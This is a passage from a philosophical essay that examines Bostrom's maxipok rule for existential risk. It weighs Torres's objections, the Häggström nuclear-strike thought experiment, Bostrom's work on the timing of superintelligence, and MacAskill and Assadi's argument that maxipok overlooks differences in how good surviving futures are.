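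Bostrom had explained the heuristic in 2014 with a comparison to chess. A chess program can't calculate every line to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and then scores the position by rough signs such as the number of pieces left and the safety of the king. A better score usually means a better chance of winning, though it doesn't guarantee a win. Bostrom suggested maxipok as a similar rough measure of value for utilitarian agents who can't calculate the effects of their actions over billions of years.

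A chess program that sometimes overvalues its queen may still play very well, and likewise a few bad answers don't refute maxipok. But this defence assumes an agreed standard of success. Chess has one, whereas Torres and Bostrom's utilitarian disagree about what counts as guiding people well. If sending $1 billion to AI safety instead of malaria prevention adds more expected lives over the next billion years, the utilitarian counts this as a success. Torres, who denies that people who never come to exist lose anything, may count it as a failure, so counting maxipok's successes cannot settle their disagreement.

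Judging maxipok by its results could still help Torres in one respect. Bostrom wants a practical guide whose direction people can be reasonably sure of, yet he says even economic growth is very hard to classify as good or bad for long-term safety. He gives the example of a university secretary who sets up a mailing list for a computer science department. The list saves everybody time, but it might also speed up dangerous AI research and so make the world worse in expectation. If people can rarely tell what reduces existential risk, a plainer heuristic, such as curing diseases that people have now, might do better even by utilitarian standards. This would depend on the decision, since some actions, such as funding a search for dangerous asteroids, have a fairly clear effect on existential risk.

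### A nuclear strike on Germany

Torres's most serious charge is that an argument like Bostrom's could justify mass killing as well as neglect. Torres's main illustration comes from the 2016 book *Here Be Dragons* by Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician. Häggström imagines an American president who learns that somebody in Germany, whose identity and location are unknown, has a one-in-a-million chance of building a weapon that would wipe out humanity. A president who accepted Bostrom's argument might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

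On the Earth-bound estimate, removing a one-in-a-million risk saves 10¹⁰ lives in expectation, about 120 times the population of Germany. If only the eight billion people now alive are counted, it saves 8,000, and the strike, monstrous in either case, would also kill far more people than it saved. Treating maxipok as a rule of thumb rather than an absolute doesn't rule out the strike, because a president who weighs the lives on both sides using the Earth-bound estimate would still find it justified.

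Häggström meant the example as a warning and generally supports longtermism. He has complained that Torres repeatedly uses his work in a way that misleadingly suggests he shares their opposition to it. Torres did mention in the Aeon essay that Häggström tends to speak favourably of longtermism, and called this perplexing. It need not be perplexing, since people who support a view often worry about what it would permit without limits.

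A defender of maxipok can reply that the strike would almost certainly increase existential risk. It would do so if it added more than a one-in-a-million chance of a wider war that ended civilization for good, and a nuclear attack on a large European country surely would. This reply is enough as advice to a president. But a commenter on *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?* took Torres's worry to be that longtermism could endorse genocide if the facts were different. If the suspect lived on a remote island with a million inhabitants and no allies, the side effects would be much smaller, and the calculation would still favour the strike.

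Another reply is that this is an old objection to consequentialism in general. Any theory that judges acts only by their results will permit killing some people to save enough others, and many rival theories permit it in extreme cases too. This is true, but counting future lives greatly lowers the probability of success needed to justify the killing. If only living people count, killing 84 million Germans would require at least a 1% chance of saving all eight billion. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a chance of about one in 120 million would be enough. Hardly anyone could tell such a small chance from zero, so it is dangerous to treat it as a justification for killing.

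The narrower reading of maxipok gives a better answer. If the rule only guides what people do with their spare altruism, they must first respect the rights of others, including the right of the people of Germany not to be killed. A donor who chooses AI safety over mosquito nets violates no such right. So limiting maxipok to impersonal altruism can answer the charge of mass killing, but it leaves much of the charge of neglect unanswered.

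Bostrom allows that existential risk can override some prohibitions. In 2002 he imagined that a laboratory had developed advanced nanotechnology, which would soon let other groups build self-replicating robots capable of destroying the biosphere. He wrote that if a country refused regulation and all persuasion failed, other states would have to use or threaten force, even before that country had attacked anyone. He called a preemptive strike in such an extreme case "a responsibility that must not be abrogated".

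Bostrom also limits intervention to cases where failure to act is highly likely to lead to existential catastrophe, and says it should be no greater than necessary. He adds that compensation might be appropriate for the country's people, since many of them would bear little or no responsibility for their leaders' actions. The president's strike on Germany meets none of these conditions. Bostrom also argues that the country would already be committing an act of aggression by endangering everyone else, which makes his case look more like self-defence than a calculation about future lives.

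These limits count against reading Bostrom as a simple maximizer. If 10¹⁶ lives were all that mattered, any reduction in risk greater than 10⁻¹⁰ would justify an attack that killed a million people, and the probability of catastrophe wouldn't need to be high. He must be relying on some other moral or practical judgment, though he doesn't say what it is.

By 2013 Bostrom was warning that people could exploit speculative risks to "rationalize self-serving aggressive action", build oppressive security bureaucracies or restrict civil liberties, and that the result could easily be a net increase in existential risk. In a note he suggested one possible way around the problem, keeping total concern about risk roughly constant while giving existential risk a larger share. People would then worry less about lesser dangers, and his examples are terrorist attacks and natural disasters that kill a few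 thousand. This might restrain a government looking for an excuse to go to war, but it would also take attention away from the sort of present deaths that Torres says longtermists neglect.

### Existing people in Bostrom's later work

In the more recent *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when humanity should launch AI far more capable than people, counting only the interests of those already alive. He separates this from the impersonal perspective, in which existential risk becomes a central concern. He had mentioned the conflict between safety and speed in 2003, but here he analyzes it in detail.

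The simplest model assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the probability of failure is *x*, launching immediately increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means when *x* is below about 97%. Bostrom has since said that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable on this basis, because the model leaves out a great deal. Later models in the paper account for safety improvements and people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, and in many of them the best choice is to delay by months or a few years.

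Maxipok could give very different advice. Suppose that a long delay would cut the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point, but everyone now alive would die of old age before the launch. Even if each of the eight billion were certain to lose 1,400 years of life, the total would equal about 1.1 × 10¹¹ hundred-year lives. One percentage point of 10¹⁶ lives is 10¹⁴ lives, roughly 900 times as many. Waiting would therefore be better on an impersonal calculation, even though the people who had to wait would have strong reason to object.

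The paper therefore shows that Bostrom doesn't treat maxipok as the only standard. He also considers giving extra weight to the worst off, which favours an earlier launch because the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain and less to lose. He had already said in a footnote to the 2002 paper that if a good future should include many of the people alive at the time, then the 150,000 deaths a day were part of an ongoing and potentially existential disaster.

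Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes existing people seriously, but it was still controversial. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom has said that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct, but that it might be part of a more plausible view or have a voice in a moral parliament. In a note introducing the paper, he says he had planned to analyse the question from the impersonal side as well, but left this for future work "which might never get done". He has not said how to combine the two analyses when they conflict.

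## What counts as an okay outcome

What maxipok recommends depends on which outcomes count as okay, and therefore on which count as existential catastrophes. In 2013 Bostrom distinguished four classes of existential catastrophe, and humanity can survive in three of them, even though the term suggests extinction.

### Bostrom's four classes

Human extinction counts as a catastrophe if it comes before technological maturity, the stage at which humanity's capabilities are close to the feasible maximum. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so descendants too different to interbreed with us would still count as survivors. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity, either because civilization collapses for good or because progress levels off. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity, but in a "dismally and irremediably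 flawed" way that yields only a small part of the possible value. One of Bostrom's examples is a rich future run by machines without conscious experience. In subsequent ruination, a mature civilization starts well but later loses its prospects permanently.

A mature civilization could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, alter human biology and build conscious computer minds. It counts as mature even if it does none of these, as long as it could develop the technology quickly if it chose to. Bostrom values maturity because it would let people reach far more resources and turn them into good lives far more efficiently. He says that flawed realization and subsequent ruination involve value judgements, whereas extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive. A humanity that never reaches maturity has therefore stagnated, however well its people live.

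In 2002 Bostrom called his four classes of existential risk bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. He defined the last three in terms of "posthumanity", a stage at which people or their successors have capacities far beyond ours. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into posthumanity. Torres describes the original definition of existential risk as covering anything that would prevent a civilization of posthumans. That description fits crunches but not shrieks and whimpers, in which posthumans exist and the future still goes badly. Torres is right that the goal was transhumanist, in that it favoured using technology to transform human beings. Bostrom later changed the wording but kept some of this view, writing in 2013 that permanently ruling out such a transformation might itself be an existential catastrophe.

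### A contented humanity as a catastrophe

Torres finds it outrageous that Bostrom's definition puts two very different futures in the same category, existential catastrophe. In one, nine billion people starve after a nuclear war. In the other, people live great lives at roughly today's level of technology for the next 800 million years, then die with dignity as the oceans evaporate.

Some existential catastrophes can be worse than others, and Bostrom says that such a catastrophe need not be bad all things considered. But under maxipok, all that matters is whether an outcome is an existential catastrophe. Suppose a government could either guarantee Torres's contented future or gamble on a technology with a 99% chance of killing everyone and a 1% chance of an okay outcome. Taken literally, maxipok favours the gamble, because the contented future has no chance of counting as okay.

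The result is even stranger if some people survive the war and their descendants rebuild civilization and eventually reach a good form of maturity. The war would then not be an existential catastrophe, so the future in which billions starved would count as okay even though the one with 800 million good years would not.

Bostrom's estimates of future population explain why he would see the contented future as a great loss. With a billion people alive at a time, 800 million years allows 8 × 10¹⁵ lives of a hundred years each. That is 80% of the 10¹⁶ lives in his Earth-bound estimate, but only about one part in 10³⁶ of the 10⁵² lives in his computer estimate. The contented future is therefore a drastic loss only compared with the cosmic futures. The modest Earth-bound future, which Bostrom uses to show how much extinction would destroy, could also count as a catastrophe if technology stalled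 well short of maturity.

Bostrom thinks a permanent plateau is unlikely, because the longer civilization lasts, the more likely it is to advance beyond the plateau or collapse. He suggests that a plateau might need a stable global regime to block new technology, perhaps with constant surveillance and drugs that act on the brain. Few people would call life under such a regime contented. These points make Torres's example of a contented future unrealistic, but they don't explain why that future should count as a catastrophe if it happened.

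### Leaving the goal open

A better argument for avoiding stagnation starts from moral uncertainty. Bostrom imagines a completely reliable genie that offers humanity any future. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that was badly flawed in ways they couldn't yet see. He concludes that people should preserve and improve their ability to recognize what is valuable and act on it. That would take better judgement and coordination as well as more technology, and the process would have to avoid corrupting people's values.

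This is a good reason to avoid a regime that stops people from ever changing course. It is a weaker reason to object to people spending thousands of years thinking about whether to develop technology further and deciding against it. By Bostrom's descriptive standard, they would still have stagnated. Yet he says in a note that humanity should ideally acquire the means to end its own existence, in the unlikely case that it concluded after long deliberation that it should. It is odd to leave room for that decision but not for a decision to stay roughly as we are. Bostrom could reply that people won't be wise enough to make either choice until they are close to maturity.

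Defenders of longtermism have pointed out that Ord avoids much of this difficulty by defining existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He also proposes a "Long Reflection" in which humanity would work out what to do with that potential. Supporters want to postpone radical enhancement and large-scale space settlement until the reflection is over. If humanity then decided never to leave Earth or become posthuman, supporters would not necessarily regard this as a catastrophe.

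Ord's definition answers much of Torres's objection to the goal, but it does so by replacing Bostrom's. Under Ord's definition, people who chose to stay at today's level of technology could have an okay outcome, though people who never had the choice might not. Torres has called the Long Reflection one of the silliest ideas they have come across, and it is hard to see how rival powers would all hold back from settling space while it lasted. Ord's definition also leaves out the victims of a war from which humanity recovers.

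### Torres's argument about space

In "Space colonization and suffering risks", a 2018 paper in the journal Futures, Torres argued that settling space could lead to lasting conflict and suffering on an enormous scale. They announced the paper in an online post, *Could the Maxipok rule have catastrophic consequences?*, and answered that it could. Torres also summarized the argument in a 2018 Nautilus article, *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*, where they assume that humanity will meet no other technologically advanced species.

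Torres expects people to diverge as they spread to other planets and into large spacecraft. Natural selection will play a part, but deliberate changes to bodies and brains will probably matter more. Eventually there will be many species with different emotions, languages, religions and governments. They may be unable to read each other's intentions, and some may doubt that the others are conscious and can feel pain.

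The resulting distrust creates what international relations scholars call a security dilemma. One side arms itself in case of attack. The other cannot tell whether the weapons are defensive, so it arms too, and war becomes more likely even if both want peace. Within a country, the state reduces this danger by keeping order. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes called the sovereign power that does this the Leviathan. Torres argues that no Leviathan could keep order across a galaxy. Gliese 581 d, a relatively close planet, is about 20 light years away, so a ship sent to stop a war there at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to arrive, and the war could be long over by then.

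Torres expects deterrence to fail too. If there were billions of species, the victim of an attack might not know whom to retaliate against. The weapons could include redirected asteroids or a particle accelerator that sets off the collapse of space. Torres also says defences have often lagged behind new weapons. A peaceful civilization might therefore attack first out of fear.

In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a commentary published on Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher quotes the conclusion of Torres's paper that, for colonizing space, "the longer the delay, the better". Bostrom, by contrast, counted delay as a loss of potential lives. Danaher reports that Torres also prefers maximin to maxipok, and so would choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

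This argument does not show that war would lead to suffering on a vast scale. Torres concludes in Nautilus that settling space could make annihilation more likely, but a weapon that annihilates a civilization may kill everyone quickly. Vast suffering would require something more, such as very long wars or victors who kept the defeated alive in misery.

War may also be less likely than Torres thinks. Danaher argues that isolated colonies with no shared resources and little communication would have few reasons to fight. MacAskill and Assadi suggest in *Beyond Existential Risk* that a star system may be easier to defend than to attack, because an attacker must hit targets from light years away and a defender can put up clouds of dust. They also suggest that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by making exact copies of itself. If every colony ship carried a copy, a Leviathan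 wouldn't have to wait for orders from Earth. But easy defence would also mean that nobody outside a star system could stop its rulers from torturing its inhabitants.

The astrobiologist Milan Cirkovic replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018). He called the Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive", but agreed that any discussion of humanity's cosmic future should consider the risk of vast suffering.

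Even if Torres is right about war, that may not count against maxipok. Bostrom's category of "flawed realization" includes a mature civilization that splits into competing factions and can never reunite. He lists war between major powers and wasteful races to colonize space among the ways such a future could go wrong, although he thinks a treaty or conquest would probably end the fighting. If early settlement made this outcome likely, following maxipok would mean waiting to settle space.

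Torres's argument against the rule is stronger if some futures are worse than extinction. Suppose one policy has a 90% chance of an okay outcome and a 10% chance of extinction, while another has a 91% chance of an okay outcome and a 9% chance of filling the galaxy with suffering. Maxipok favours the second policy because it counts both failures as equally bad. Bostrom set aside risks of "hellish severity" in 2013 and made an exception for hellish futures in his 2014 talk, so he would presumably break the rule here.

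Maximin would avoid that mistake, but it ignores how likely the worst case is. Danaher objects that guarding against every barely plausible disaster would require extreme caution in many everyday activities. Maximin could also encourage the pre-emptive violence that Torres fears. In *The Case Against the Stars* (2026), Caleb Peppiatt defends the more limited restriction that people should take no irreversible step in colonizing space until they have shown that they can control suffering.

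### When a safer future is a worse one

MacAskill and Assadi object that maxipok ignores differences among okay outcomes. In their example, small terrorist groups can build bioweapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would lower this century's risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and reduce the value of civilization by 5% at all future times. If extinction is worth 0 and survival without the government is worth 1, the options compare as follows:

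| Option | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 99% | 1 | 0.99 |
| World government | 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Maxipok favours the world government, even though that option has the lower expected value. MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of a choice into its existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe, and its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. Here the existential impact is a gain of 0.01 and the trajectory impact is a loss of 0.05. The world government would be worth having only if it reduced the value of the future by less than 1%.

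MacAskill and Assadi argue that maxipok depends on Dichotomy, their name for the assumption that nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or very good, whatever anyone does. If so, the only important thing people can change is the chance of ending up in the good group. Bostrom has accepted something similar, writing that the concept of existential risk is less useful if futures vary continuously in value. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to believe in Dichotomy.

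Bostrom suggests that any sufficiently good civilization will gradually approach the best possible one. MacAskill and Assadi reply by imagining an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. A more sophisticated version of Bostrom's suggestion is that very rich people run out of things to buy for themselves and spend the rest of their money on doing good. But some people's selfish wants may have no limit, and others may spend their fortunes building ever more temples to their god.

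Value might also have an upper limit that most surviving civilizations would nearly reach. This has some intuitive appeal. MacAskill and Assadi describe a future with a hundred billion happy, free people at any time, and say that, intuitively, no better future could justify accepting a 99.9% chance of painless extinction instead. But they find it very implausible that badness has a similar limit. If a good future on this scale is close to the upper limit, while misery could fill some 10²² star systems, even a minuscule chance of the miserable future would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. A theory with that implication might favour extinction, which would make it a poor defence of maxipok.

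The remaining reason is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other likely use. Nearly every other future would then be almost worthless compared with one devoted to that use. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. In one survey they cite, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's perception of light, sound and weight grows much more slowly than the stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way.

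Even if one use of resources is far better than the rest, different groups may control different parts of space. If groups devoted to the best use held 30% of the resources, the future would have roughly 30% of its possible value, which is neither worthless nor nearly perfect. MacAskill and Assadi also argue that someone unsure whether Dichotomy is true should usually give some probability to futures of middling value.

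A defender could still say that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects, because the effects of everything else fade over millions of years. But MacAskill and Assadi think values or institutions are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. For example, a dictator might use ten years in power to secure another twenty, and then use advanced AI to stay in power forever. They add that if only extinction had lasting effects, the right rule would be to maximize the chance that civilization survives. That rule would give no reason to prevent AI from replacing humanity, since the AI would still be a civilization of human origin.

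### Replies to MacAskill and Assadi

The most useful reply comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, who also defended maxipok as a heuristic. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi attack an unusually strong form of the rule, which is why they need such a strong form of Dichotomy to support it. His weaker version of Dichotomy is that most permanent and predictable changes for the worse would leave the future with less than 10% of the value it could have had. Such changes would be existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them.

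The world government example depends on the loss being only 5%. If permanent authoritarian rule destroyed 95% of the future's value, the government would be a catastrophe and maxipok would rule it out. Maxipok would also rule it out if the government had a 2% chance of becoming such a tyranny permanently, because the probability of an okay outcome would fall from 99% to 98%. Bostrom warned in 2013 that a state strong enough to monitor everyone could create serious existential risks of its own. Cotton-Barratt says only "most", and accepts that dividing space between a good civilization and a bad one would be an exception.

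Another commenter argued that dividing space among a huge number of groups would support Dichotomy. Good and bad groups would average out, so most futures would have similar total value, and the important thing would be to survive until the division. The argument works if the groups' values vary independently. But if they all inherit their values from the few societies that first settle space, improving those societies would change the average.

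Maxipok may also be easier for rivals to agree on, which would be a serious practical advantage. A commenter pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should last forever. However, some of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals don't require agreement on lasting values, including a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and treaties that expire unless countries renew them.

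### Whose interests the alternatives serve

MacAskill and Assadi, like Torres, have reasons to delay settling space, but they disagree with Torres about what should replace maxipok. *Against Maxipok* says that its argument does not make reducing existential risk any less valuable in absolute terms. MacAskill and Assadi want longtermists to also work on other ways of improving the distant future, whereas Torres wants people alive now to count for more.

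The difference is clearer if authoritarian control in the world government example would begin only after everyone now alive had died. The government would then remove a 1% risk of extinction for the eight billion people living today, saving up to 80 million of them in expectation. MacAskill and Assadi's calculation would hardly change, because the present generation is such a small part of the future. Torres might also reject the government, since they want whoever lives later to live well, but for them the 80 million lives would be a major reason to accept it.

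MacAskill and Assadi recommend replacing maxipok with work on "grand challenges", problems where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. On Bostrom's Earth-bound estimate, 0.1% of the future is 10¹³ lives. Saving a billion people from poverty or disease would be 10,000 times too small to meet that threshold, unless it also changed the long-term future.
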